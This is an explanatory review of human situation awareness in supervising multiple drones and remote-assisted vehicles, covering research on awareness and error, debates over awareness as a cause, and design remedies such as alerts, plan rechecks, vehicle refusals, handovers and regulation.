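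When pilots were less sure where a drone was, they often looked first at the wrong object and then at the right one. The wrong object tended to be one they had dealt with recently. This evidence is informal, but it fits the idea that operators mix up vehicles when they move quickly between them. The pilots corrected their gaze quickly, and nobody recorded whether such a mix-up ever led to a command for the wrong drone.

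This method measures only where the pilot thinks a drone is. A pilot could look straight at C within half a second and still believe it was moving.

### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

Researchers can also infer operators' beliefs from their actions, without questioning them. *Real-Time Assessment of Bystander Situation Awareness in Drone-Assisted First Aid* (2025) describes methods in which trained observers rate behaviour that they think reflects awareness, and others that infer awareness from how well people do the task. Such methods work in real operations, but the same behaviour can come from different beliefs. An operator who approves a plan that endangers C may not know that C has stopped, may expect it to stay where it is, or may have pressed the wrong button. Cummings and Mitchell's measure of waiting time due to lost awareness depends on such an inference.

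### Do operators who know more perform better?

If wrong beliefs cause errors, operators who score higher on factual questions should usually perform better. Two recent studies measured both.

*FleetScape* (2026) presents a mixed-reality display that shows miniature drones flying around a model of the site. Six experienced pilots used it to inspect simulated buildings with 5, 10 and 15 drones. Each session lasted seven minutes and included three pauses for questions.

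| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on questions about the drones' status (maximum 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Score on questions about mission progress (maximum 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| SART score | 7.7 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

When the fleet grew from 5 drones to 10, pilots' knowledge of the drones' status fell by about a quarter, but each drone covered almost as many inspection points as before. A company that looked only at output would have missed the drop in knowledge. Coverage per drone fell with 15 drones, but the fleet covered about 480 of the site's 532 points, so some drones may have been running out of points to inspect.

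The questions also changed in difficulty as the fleet grew. Scores rose from 0.65 to 0.80 on a question about which buildings had drones working on them. With 15 drones and five buildings, "all of them" was probably often correct. Questions about stopped drones may have become harder, because the simulator produced more GPS faults in larger fleets. Workload also rose, and six pilots were too few to separate the effect of a worse picture from the effect of being busier.

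Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, kept the number of robots at 20. Thirty-one people used a tablet to guide the simulated robots towards a target. They received messages about hazards that the robots could not detect and marked those areas on a map. They could also push robots along by swiping. The hazards appeared at scattered points in one task, moved in another and spread in the third. Each participant did all three tasks twice, answered 28 factual questions during each one and completed a SART questionnaire afterwards.

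The researchers measured performance as the distance between the target and the centre of the robots still working, so a smaller number is better. On the second attempt, people with higher SAGAT scores tended to get the robots closer, with a correlation of −0.61. Knowledge of the current situation (−0.64) and predictions of what would happen next (−0.60) correlated more strongly with performance than understanding what the situation meant (−0.32). SART scores had no significant relationship with performance.

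The relationship between the two awareness scores is unclear. Wattearachchi and colleagues say that people who knew more also rated their awareness higher, but they report a correlation of −0.51, which would mean that people who knew more tended to rate their awareness lower. The minus sign may be a misprint. If it is correct, the result would show how self-ratings can go wrong.

Wattearachchi and colleagues write that objective awareness influenced performance, but their data can't establish that. Better performance could instead have improved awareness, since it is easier to say where the robots are once they have gathered near the target. A quick, attentive person might also do well on both the questions and the task. And the researchers focused on the second attempt partly because it had more significant correlations, which makes the relationship look more reliable than it may be.

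Another of their results is hard to explain with a simple causal account. Between the first and second attempts, the median distance from the target fell from 7.8 to 2.5 metres with scattered hazards and rose from 2.4 to 9.5 metres with moving ones. Overall SAGAT scores did not change significantly in either case, so something other than the knowledge SAGAT tested must have caused much of the change in performance.

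The distance measure is also a weak indicator of unsafe commands. It leaves out robots disabled by a hazard, so an operator who fails to mark a hazard and loses five robots could still get a good result if the other 15 reach the target.

### The case against awareness as a cause

Investigators and researchers have often treated poor awareness as a cause of accidents. *Situation Awareness and Team Performance* cites Hartel, Smith and Prince, who reviewed more than 200 aviation mishaps and found that a lack of situation awareness was the leading causal factor.

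In *Situation Awareness*, Flach (1995) considered "situation awareness" a useful term for describing a phenomenon but warned that using it as a cause leads to circular reasoning. An investigator might write that the operator approved B's plan because they had lost awareness of C. If the only evidence for the lost awareness is that the operator approved the plan, the investigator has restated the error without explaining it. Flach called such explanations simple, easy to understand and wrong, and expected them to hinder research into how a system's design affects performance.

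Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, made a broader complaint about popular psychological explanations, using complacency as their main example. They argued that such explanations replace one label with another instead of breaking it into things a researcher can measure, that no evidence can count against them, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. An investigator could say that an operator who never looked at C had lost awareness, and say the same of one who looked at C for ten seconds and then approved the plan. Because the explanation fits both cases, an investigator can't use it to work out what to fix. Dekker and Hollnagel recommended paying less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to what people do.

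Dekker later argued that the label also harms people. *The danger of losing situation awareness* (Dekker, 2015) describes a criminal case in which prosecutors argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and was therefore negligent in an accident that killed two people. For Dekker, a loss of awareness is only "the difference between what you knew then versus what I know now". Any accident investigator can find something the operator did not know.

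This is a form of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. An investigator studying the conflict between B and C would start with C, look at the recorded map and quickly see that C had stopped. The operator had three other drones to think about, a problem on D's camera and no reason to single out C.

Leveson similarly argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that investigators with hindsight tend to stop at the operator, whose actions came closest to the accident, and overlook the design that made those actions seem sensible. One of Leveson's examples is the 1995 crash of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia. The crew entered the letter R into the flight computer, expecting it to select the Rozo beacon near the airport. The computer instead selected the Romeo beacon near Bogotá, and the jet turned towards it and later hit a mountain.

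The official report listed four causes, all of them about the crew, including a lack of situational awareness. In a later lawsuit, a jury assigned a quarter of the responsibility to the companies that supplied the flight computer and its navigation data. The crew did have a false belief about where the aircraft was going, so it was reasonable for the report to mention awareness. But a list that covers only the crew gives nobody a reason to change the navigation database.

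### The reply

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens answered Dekker and Hollnagel in 2008. They cited a large body of experiments and argued that situation awareness is distinct from performance and that researchers can measure it through behaviour, physiology and ratings. In *Situation Awareness* (2015), Wickens again emphasised the difference between being aware of a situation and deciding what to do about it.

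The accuracy of an operator's picture and the operator's performance can vary separately, so they are not two names for the same thing. This is a good answer to the charge of circularity. Wattearachchi and colleagues describe an earlier study in which fighter pilots had better SAGAT scores in a new aircraft but did not perform better on their missions, partly because they had not yet adapted their tactics. An operator with a wrong picture can also act safely, as would have happened if the operator had approved B's plan late enough while still being wrong about C.

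However, the answer works only when somebody has measured awareness separately. A researcher can do this with a simulator and a list of questions, but an investigator may have to infer the operator's state of mind from the wreckage. Investigators of the school bus incident in Austin have not said what the remote agent believed, so "lost awareness" is still only a label for the agent's wrong answer.

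In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, Endsley argued that many critics had misread the three-level model. Some took the levels as a fixed sequence, although an operator who expects B to divert may use that prediction to decide where to look next. *Situation awareness* (Carsten and Vanderhaegen, 2015) introduced a journal debate in which Endsley also rejected the idea that the term implies blaming the operator, and said that it helps show how to improve a system's design. That is true of much of the research, since a designer who learns that operators don't notice stopped drones will probably change the display. But Dekker's examples show that prosecutors and coroners do use the term to blame people.

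Researchers still disagree about how well awareness predicts performance. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, cite Endsley's 2021 review of 243 studies. Among those that used objective measures, 89 per cent found that awareness predicted performance, with an average correlation of 0.46. Bakdash and colleagues, who pooled 678 results from 77 papers, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They also argued that Endsley's review overestimated the relationship by selecting results according to their statistical significance.

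Endsley and Sasangohar reply that Bakdash and colleagues ignored which aspects of awareness should affect which aspects of performance. Their objection is reasonable, since knowing C's battery charge won't help an operator keep C away from B. But researchers have to choose the relevant pairs before they see the results. Otherwise they can explain away any weak correlation by saying the study compared the wrong things, and Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint about unfalsifiable explanations would apply again. Even a correlation of 0.46 leaves nearly four-fifths of the variation in performance unexplained, and it does not show whether awareness affects performance or performance affects awareness.

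### Awareness across people and machines

Some researchers accept much of Dekker's criticism but keep the concept of situation awareness. Salmon, Walker and Stanton argue in *Broken components versus broken systems* that systems, not people, lose it. They would study how information moves among all the people and equipment involved instead of testing one person's knowledge.

In the case of B and C, the map showed that C had stopped, but no part of the system compared this with the plan waiting for approval. An investigator who looks only at the operator might recommend training, while one who looks at the whole system would notice the missing comparison and might recommend an automatic check, which would work even if the operator's belief stayed wrong.

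This approach is probably better for finding remedies, and it fits STPA, in which both people and software have process models. But calling a stored position part of "awareness" stretches the word. The approach also doesn't show whether the operator would have acted differently with a correct belief, which a company needs to know before paying for a better display.

### What would count as a cause

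A claim that a false belief caused a wrong command should pass a test with three conditions:

- Researchers measured or changed the belief before the operator gave the command.
- They held workload constant, because a busy operator may both know less and make more mistakes.
- Correcting the belief prevented the wrong command.

A simulator could provide all of these. Operators would supervise the same four drones with the same tasks. In every trial, C would stop while its symbol on the map kept moving. Just before B's plan arrived, half the operators would receive a short message that C had stopped, and the others an equally long message about the weather at the base. If the false belief causes the unsafe approvals, the message about C should reduce them and the weather message should not. The researchers would also have to count how often operators refused safe plans, in case the message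 about C just made them more cautious.

The multi-vehicle studies compare with that test as follows:

| Study | Was the belief measured or changed first? | Was workload held constant? | Did correcting the belief prevent a wrong command? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wattearachchi and colleagues | Measured during the task | Same tasks, but workload could differ between people | Not tested |
| *FleetScape* | Measured during the task | No, it rose with fleet size | Not tested |
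| Shillig and colleagues | Measured, for location only | No | Not tested |
| Cummings and Mitchell | No, inferred from behaviour | No | Not tested |
| Monk and colleagues | Asked about, but accuracy not reported | No, the number of aircraft changed | Not tested |
| Breslow and colleagues | Estimated from eye movements | Not established | Alerts reduced damage from missed threats |

None of these studies meets all three conditions. Wang and colleagues nearly met the workload condition, since workload did not differ significantly between their three displays, but their participants gave no commands and so could not make command errors. In *Situation Awareness in Multiple UAV Control*, people made more errors and had lower awareness with two drones than with one, but their workload was also higher, which could explain both the errors and the lower awareness.

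### Late responses and wrong commands

The evidence is better for late or missing responses. Alerts helped operators notice route deviations much sooner in Porat and colleagues' study and prevent damage to drones in Breslow and colleagues' study. In both cases, operators responded sooner or more often after receiving information they seemed to lack. It is reasonable to conclude that operators often fail to act because they don't know they need to, although an alert can also work by showing them what to do next, without improving their picture of the fleet.

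That conclusion doesn't apply to wrong commands. An operator who has not noticed that C has stopped may do nothing about C. To approve a dangerous plan for B, the operator must also rely on where they think C is, or not consider C at all. An alert that gets an operator to act sooner could make matters worse if the operator still has a false belief about another drone.

Operators in the multi-vehicle experiments did give some wrong commands. Cummings and Mitchell's operators attacked cancelled targets more often in busier sessions, but the researchers did not test whether the operators still believed the targets were valid. Manzey and colleagues came closer to showing that a wrong picture causes error, using a single simulated system in which about half of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid. The false information came before the error, but people can follow advice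 they don't believe, particularly when checking it takes time.

A false belief might also explain why the two NASA pilots turned back towards their routes too soon. A researcher could repeat that experiment, pause it just before the turn and ask the pilots whether the other aircraft was still a threat. If pilots who wrongly answered "no" turned back unless they were corrected, the false belief would be a cause in the ordinary sense. Pilots who answered "yes" and turned back anyway would need a different remedy, such as a rule about how long to wait.

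## What keeps the picture accurate or makes a wrong one harmless?

A company can give operators better information, such as an alert that drone C has stopped, so they hold fewer false beliefs. It can also change the system so a command based on a false belief does less harm, for instance by checking drone B's plan automatically.

The available remedies act at different points in the loop of commands and feedback:

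| Point in the loop | What can go wrong | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Information reaches the operator | The operator misses a change | Alerts, sounds, event timelines |
| The operator judges a proposal | The operator misjudges the planner | Displays of reasons and uncertainty |
| The operator gives a command or answer | It is late or wrong | Expiry times, clearer questions, a second person |
| The vehicle carries it out | The situation has changed | Rechecks, refusal by the vehicle |
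| One person takes over from another | Knowledge gets lost | Handover procedures, shift design, training |

### Alerts and sounds

Alerts have the best evidence of any remedy for missed changes, mainly from the experiments by Porat and colleagues and by Breslow and colleagues.

Each alert in those experiments concerned one vehicle in trouble. The operator of B and C needed to know how a change in one drone affected a decision about another. If the system reports only that C has stopped, the operator has to work out that B's plan depends on C. The system can make that connection for them by reporting that C has stopped short of B's proposed route, but only if it records which vehicles each plan depends on.

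The system also needs to alert the operator if a waiting plan becomes urgent, as drone D's request did when the wind picked up. The alert has to come early enough for the operator to finish another job and then review the plan. If the other job can take 60 seconds and the review takes 40, the system must send the alert at least 100 seconds before the plan has to start.

Alerts can also discourage unnecessary commands, as an alert for stationary cars did in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026). Bogg and Birrell had expected operators without the alert to miss more cars that needed help. They think the alert reassured operators that doing nothing was acceptable. The same reassurance could make an operator slower to help a car that really is stuck.

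Sound can reach an operator who is looking at something else. Birsen Donmez and colleagues tested a continuous sound that changed as a simulated drone drifted off course, with 39 military personnel supervising one drone or several. People reacted to deviations 1.9 seconds sooner than with one-off alerts. But when they supervised several drones, the continuous sound interfered with their responses to late arrivals.

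Operators with many vehicles may come to depend on alerts for nearly everything. Scheff (2021), in *HAT m:N Cognitive Task Analysis (CTA)*, describes a NASA study in which aviation experts supervised 12 simulated delivery drones and then 100. They followed each of the 12 drones on the map, but with 100 they paid attention mainly to drones with problems and relied more on the lists at the sides of the screen. This approach is sensible for so many drones, but it works only for problems the software can detect.

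### Catching up after an interruption

An operator who returns from an interruption may have missed several alerts. *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Scott, Mercier and colleagues, 2006) tested a timeline of past events as a way to catch up.

Nine students each supervised four simulated drones for 35 minutes. They had to go to another room six times and spend about two minutes finding places on an online map. Everyone had a message history that showed critical events in red. Some also had a timeline with an icon for each event, such as a new threat or a drone changing its route, and could click an icon to see the map as it was at that moment. Others could also replay part of the mission at about ten times normal speed.

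Students with a timeline noticed 90 per cent of the events that happened while they were away, against 75 per cent without one, but they did not recover significantly faster. When the right response was simple, the timeline seemed to slow them down, because they went through both the icons and the messages before acting. Several found it cluttered. They relied on the icons for threats and targets, and used the drone-status icons only when the researchers asked them to list what had happened.

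The timeline also did little to improve harder decisions. In one case, a threat had appeared on a drone's route and was drifting south, so the best detour was to the north. Students with the timeline were more likely to notice such events but no better at choosing the best response. Scott and colleagues report significantly better decisions in the simple cases, but the p-value was 0.102, just above their lenient threshold of 0.1.

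The first results came from only nine students. *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations* (Scott, Wan and colleagues, 2008) later described the replay as beneficial, particularly for people who had missed complex changes, which is a firmer claim than those results justify. A later experiment gives better support. According to the University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations*, interruption aids helped people recover faster and more accurately in a simulated mission with a team of drone operators and a commander.

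A timeline for the four delivery drones should probably show only events that affect a decision the operator still has to make, such as drone C stopping while drone B's plan awaits approval. The display should also make clear which map is live, because a replay window puts an old map near the current one, and a hurried operator could read a drone's position from the wrong map.

A display feature meant to help with one vehicle can also disrupt an operator's view of the fleet. An early version of the mixed-reality display in *FleetScape* automatically centred on the selected drone, zoomed in and followed it. Pilots said this disrupted their awareness of the wider mission, so the designers switched to a gentler zoom. All the pilots in the evaluation used the same display, so their awareness scores can't show whether a miniature 3D model works better than a flat map.

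### Showing the planner's reasons

An operator who sees only a recommendation has to trust it or redo the planner's work. A more transparent display also shows the reasons for the recommendation, so the operator can check them for mistakes.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested this with people directing a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered a second as an alternative. Its first choice was wrong in three missions out of eight because of outside information, such as intelligence reports. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review of five experiments, gives results that work out as follows:

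| What the display showed | Correct recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | 76% | 55% |
| The plan and the agent's reasons | 87% | 67% |
| The plan, the reasons and what was uncertain | 89% | 81% |

Mercado and colleagues found that people accepted 45 per cent of the wrong plans with the simplest display and 19 per cent with the fullest, with no increase in workload or response time.

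Later experiments had less encouraging results when the advice was wrong. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each chose between two vehicles in 200 short missions, with advice from a planner that was right 75 per cent of the time. The more transparent display made the planner's mistakes visible. For example, if the planner had left out rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from its chart.

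With this display, students accepted more correct advice, decided faster and reported less workload. But they didn't reject more of the wrong advice, and accepting wrong advice is the error more likely to put a vehicle in danger. Several earlier experiments had found the same bias towards agreeing, and one found that transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. A detailed explanation may look convincing to someone who doesn't check it.

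Some students also saw whether the planner was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90 or 60 per cent. The labels had no overall benefit. When the planner was only somewhat confident, students rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice. Even then the advice was more likely to be right than wrong, and the label didn't indicate what to check. The uncertainty notes in the 2016 experiment worked better, perhaps because they were more specific, warning for example that fog might affect a vehicle's speed.

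More detail can also undo an improvement. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which an agent suggested route changes for a convoy. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog, but this benefit disappeared when the display also showed the age of the fog report. A time stamp can show that a plan relies on old information, but the operator still has to judge whether an hour-old report matters.

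Letting operators choose how much detail the display shows doesn't seem to help. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people who could choose were no more accurate than people with a fixed display.

It is also unclear whether transparent displays work by improving operators' mental models. Only one of the five experiments in Bhaskara's review measured situation awareness, and none directly tested what people had learned about the agent.

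### Plans that expire and plans that the system rechecks

Software can also check whether a plan is out of date. The simplest way is to give each plan an expiry time, after which the "approve" button stops working and the fleet controller has to make a new plan from current positions.

A recheck tests the plan more directly. The fleet controller stores the conditions that make a plan safe and checks them again after the operator approves it, just before the drone acts. The table compares different versions of these safeguards in a case where the operator approves drone B's plan after 30 seconds, believing that drone C has gone.

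| Safeguard | What happens at 30 seconds | Do B and C come too close? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan expires after 60 seconds | B sets off | Yes |
| Plan expires after 20 seconds | The system rejects the approval and makes a new plan | No, if the new plan allows for C moving again |
| Recheck that no drone is within 100 m of the crossing point | C is 150 m away, so B sets off | Yes |
| Recheck that C has passed the crossing point or is on schedule to do so | C has stopped, so B waits | No |
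| Hold C until B reaches the crossing point | B sets off and C stays where it is | No |

An expiry time limits a plan's age, but a recent plan can still be unsafe. The 20-second limit works here partly by luck. If the operator had approved the plan at the last permitted moment, B and C would have come within about 106 metres of each other, just outside the 100-metre limit. If the crane had moved five seconds earlier, the gap would have been 53 metres.

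Short limits also put pressure on the operator. If a plan takes 40 seconds to check but expires after 20, the operator is back in the endless review cycle that Johnson and colleagues described.

The recheck has to test the fleet controller's assumption that C would be out of the way before B arrived. A simple distance rule would have let B go, because C was far enough from the crossing point when the operator approved the plan. Software that predicted C's path by assuming it would stay still would also have let B go.

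Even a good recheck can come too early to catch a problem. Suppose the operator approves the plan after five seconds, while C is still on schedule. B sets off, C stops five seconds later, and the crane moves out of the way at 55 seconds. Both drones reach the crossing point at 65 seconds. The system therefore has to keep checking the plan's conditions while B flies and respond safely if one fails, for example by stopping B before the crossing.

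Holding C removes the need to predict when it will move. In the original example, C would wait only ten seconds longer than it did for the crane, and the drones would stay at least 106 metres apart. The operator would still be wrong about C, but the error would no longer affect B's plan. However, an operator who later saw C hovering in front of a clear route might order it to move, so the screen should explain the hold.

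In *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions*, Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues (2022) describe software that used similar checks on real robots. They developed it for a DARPA underground exploration contest in which one person had to supervise the whole team. The software checked conditions before and after every task, and it could send a robot into a cave only after the supervisor decided "go". The check afterwards guards against assuming that a robot has done what its operator told it to do. If a task failed, the software retried it several times before reporting the failure.

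An earlier version required the supervisor to start most tasks and confirm that they had worked. This gave the supervisor less to remember but more to do, so the team automated more of the steps. The newer software could also relax some deadlines if it couldn't find a schedule that met them all, for example by letting set-up run into the time for exploration. That is reasonable for a set-up deadline but would be dangerous for a drone's battery reserve, so designers need to specify which conditions the software may never relax.

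### Vehicles that refuse commands

A vehicle can also run its own checks, often with newer information about its surroundings than the operator has. In the Simplex architecture, an established method, a complex controller that engineers can't fully verify runs the vehicle most of the time. When the vehicle approaches a safety limit, a separate module switches to a simpler controller that they have verified. For drone B, the limit might be 100 metres from another drone, and the simpler controller might make it hover.

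In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) apply this pattern to a system with many AI components. The AI proposes actions, and a separate rules engine checks each consequential action against fixed limits before it can take effect. They argue that control has to mean "a check that can refuse an action". Their strongest results come from aerodynamic simulations and space operations, so the results give little evidence of how well such a check would catch a supervisor's mistakes.

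Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a driverless car to check any manoeuvre that its remote supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the car must refuse it and put itself into a safe state.

A vehicle that can overrule a mistaken person can also overrule a correct one. Suppose a road crew is waving traffic through a red light, and a remote agent, whose job is to handle such exceptions, correctly tells a driverless car to go. If the car refuses every instruction to pass a red light, it will block the road.

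If operators rarely make mistakes, even an accurate check can refuse more safe commands than unsafe ones. Suppose operators give 10,000 commands, ten of them unsafe. A check that catches 90 per cent of the unsafe commands and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the safe ones will produce about 109 refusals, of which only nine are justified. Operators who get used to unjustified refusals will probably start overriding them, and may then override the justified ones too. If the check wrongly refuses only one safe command in 10,000, about nine in ten refusals are justified.

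Whether a wrong refusal is acceptable depends on what the vehicle does next. A reasonable rule for a stationary car is that it moves only if both the car and the agent agree. This rule would have kept the Waymo in Austin stopped despite the agent's answer, if the car had correctly recognised the bus's signals. But the rule can strand cars when agents are busy, as the San Francisco blackout showed. A drone with a low battery can't wait long, so its fallback should be a landing site that needs no further approval.

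A refusal protects against an error only if the safety check doesn't rely on the information that caused the error. If a faulty position report puts C's symbol in the wrong place on the map, a safety check that uses the same report will be wrong too. B would need its own way of detecting C, such as a camera or a direct radio signal from C.

### Clearer questions and a second person

When a vehicle can't check an answer for itself, the company can make a wrong answer less likely. The prompt in Austin combined two questions and asked for a single verdict. The car could instead ask what the agent sees:

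- Is the vehicle a school bus?
- Are its red lights flashing?
- Is a stop arm out?

The agent could answer "yes", "no" or "can't tell" to each question, and the software would apply the traffic law. If the car stayed put after any "yes" or "can't tell" about the lights or the stop arm, one mistaken press would not be enough to release it. Separate answers would also help investigators see which belief was wrong. However, the design would mean a longer wait and more work for the agent, and a car that stayed put after every "can't tell" might block traffic in fog. The case for this design rests on reasoning, so a company should test it on recorded incidents before relying on it.

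For the most dangerous questions, a second agent could also answer. If each agent is wrong once in 1,000 answers and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong once in a million. But agents looking at the same dark or outdated image are likely to make the same mistake. If half of all errors come from images that would mislead anyone, both agents will be wrong about once in 2,000 answers, so the second agent only halves the error rate.

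The second agent should answer before seeing the first agent's reply, because people rely too much on an answer they see first. Giving the second agent a different camera view would also help. If only one request in 100 needs a second agent, the extra work is about 1 per cent. During a blackout or a flood, however, many of the risky requests could arrive together.

### Handovers, shifts and training

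An overloaded operator can hand vehicles to a colleague, but the colleague needs an accurate picture of them. The experts in NASA's walkthrough of delivery operations estimated that one person could manage from five to 20 drones, with an average estimate of 13. Smith and colleagues left open how operators should hand over several drones at once. The experts in Scheff's study felt able to cope without a handover even with 100 drones, but they faced only two problems in each simulation.

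*Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) looked at handovers in more detail. It was produced by ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and used a computer model of a supervisor with up to 100 delivery drones and a specialist who takes over drones in unexpected situations. When a drone lost its radio link, the supervisor's workload rose only slightly if the specialist took over immediately, and more if the supervisor had to deal with the problem.

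The result depends on assumptions about how much work each task involves. The model estimates the supervisor's workload but not whether the specialist understands what the drone was doing. ASSURE had planned experiments with people but replaced them with more modelling in September 2021.

A good handover procedure would cover each drone's position, its last command and any pending decision. The new operator would repeat this back, and the first operator would stay responsible until then. But people skip steps, as the pilot at Nogales did when matching the controls was required. Software could enforce the important steps, for example by blocking the transfer of drone B while a plan for B awaits approval. It would need an exception for emergencies, such as an operator falling ill.

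Companies can also schedule work so that fewer handovers are necessary. In ASSURE's model, supervisors spend the last 20 minutes before a break taking only deliveries that can finish in time, so every drone has landed when the break starts. If drones launch ten at a time every 30 seconds, a fleet of 100 takes five minutes to reach full size, and the supervisor has the full fleet for 95 minutes of a two-hour work period. If the number of drones rises and falls steadily, the company loses only about a tenth of the supervisor's capacity. The method suits short trips such as 20-minute deliveries, but not a ship's week-long voyage.

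ASSURE also found that the length of shifts and breaks made no significant difference to workload. But its basic model assumes that a supervisor performs as well at the end of a shift as at the start, so this finding isn't evidence that long shifts are safe. Adding a model of lost sleep had a negligible effect on workload in the delivery task. In a second scenario, where up to 11 drones start and monitor controlled fires, supervisors with less sleep took longer to complete tasks. That delay could matter even when workload stays the same, because a plan may go out of date in the meantime.

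ASSURE's analysis suggests that training people to recognise and judge critical situations may be more useful than having them memorise facts beyond what the job requires. It identified 78 possible causes of decision errors, 18 of which involve automation. Four of those 18 are hardware or software failures, and the other 14 concern people's biases about automation, particularly how much they trust or understand it.

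In training, operators of the four-drone fleet would practise with a drone that stops by itself, a planner that proposes an unsafe route and a "resume" command that has an unexpected effect. They should repeat the relevant exercises after a software update. Training is still a poor substitute for fixing a display that uses the same label for two different states.

ASSURE's analysis found that all nine types of remedy it considered, from display design to staff selection, might help with all six classes of hazard, and it did not estimate how often each hazard occurs. A company therefore can't use it to decide which remedy to adopt first.

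### Rules on how many vehicles one person may supervise

The FAA's Part 107 rules for small drones prohibit one person from operating several aircraft at once, which ASSURE described in 2022 as a limit on uses such as delivery and firefighting. The FAA can waive the rule for individual operators, and drone light shows rely on such waivers. In August 2025 the agency proposed separate rules, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. The proposal shifted some responsibility from individual pilots to companies, so the 2022 position is a poor guide to what a company may now be able to do.

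The approaches for cars and ships focus more on who is responsible. Germany's law requires a human technical supervisor who can approve manoeuvres and switch off a car's automated driving. A working group of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master who can intervene when necessary, though the master may not need to be on board.

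A fixed limit on vehicles per person is easy to enforce, but it treats monitoring 15 healthy drones as harder than directing three through a difficult mission. Regulators could instead ask a company to demonstrate what happens when several vehicles need help at once, when an approved plan becomes unsafe and when an operator gives a wrong command. This test would take more effort to design and inspect, and regulators would have to vary the scenarios because a company could prepare for specific ones.

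Regulators also have to decide who is responsible when a vehicle refuses a command. One pilot in Smith and colleagues' study expected to be liable for decisions that went wrong and said, "if I'm unable to affect the outcome, then I have no meaningful control." If a drone rejects a correct order to land and then falls on someone, it would be unfair to blame the operator who gave the order. An investigator could establish that the drone had rejected a correct order only if the system had recorded the command, the refusal and the information behind each.
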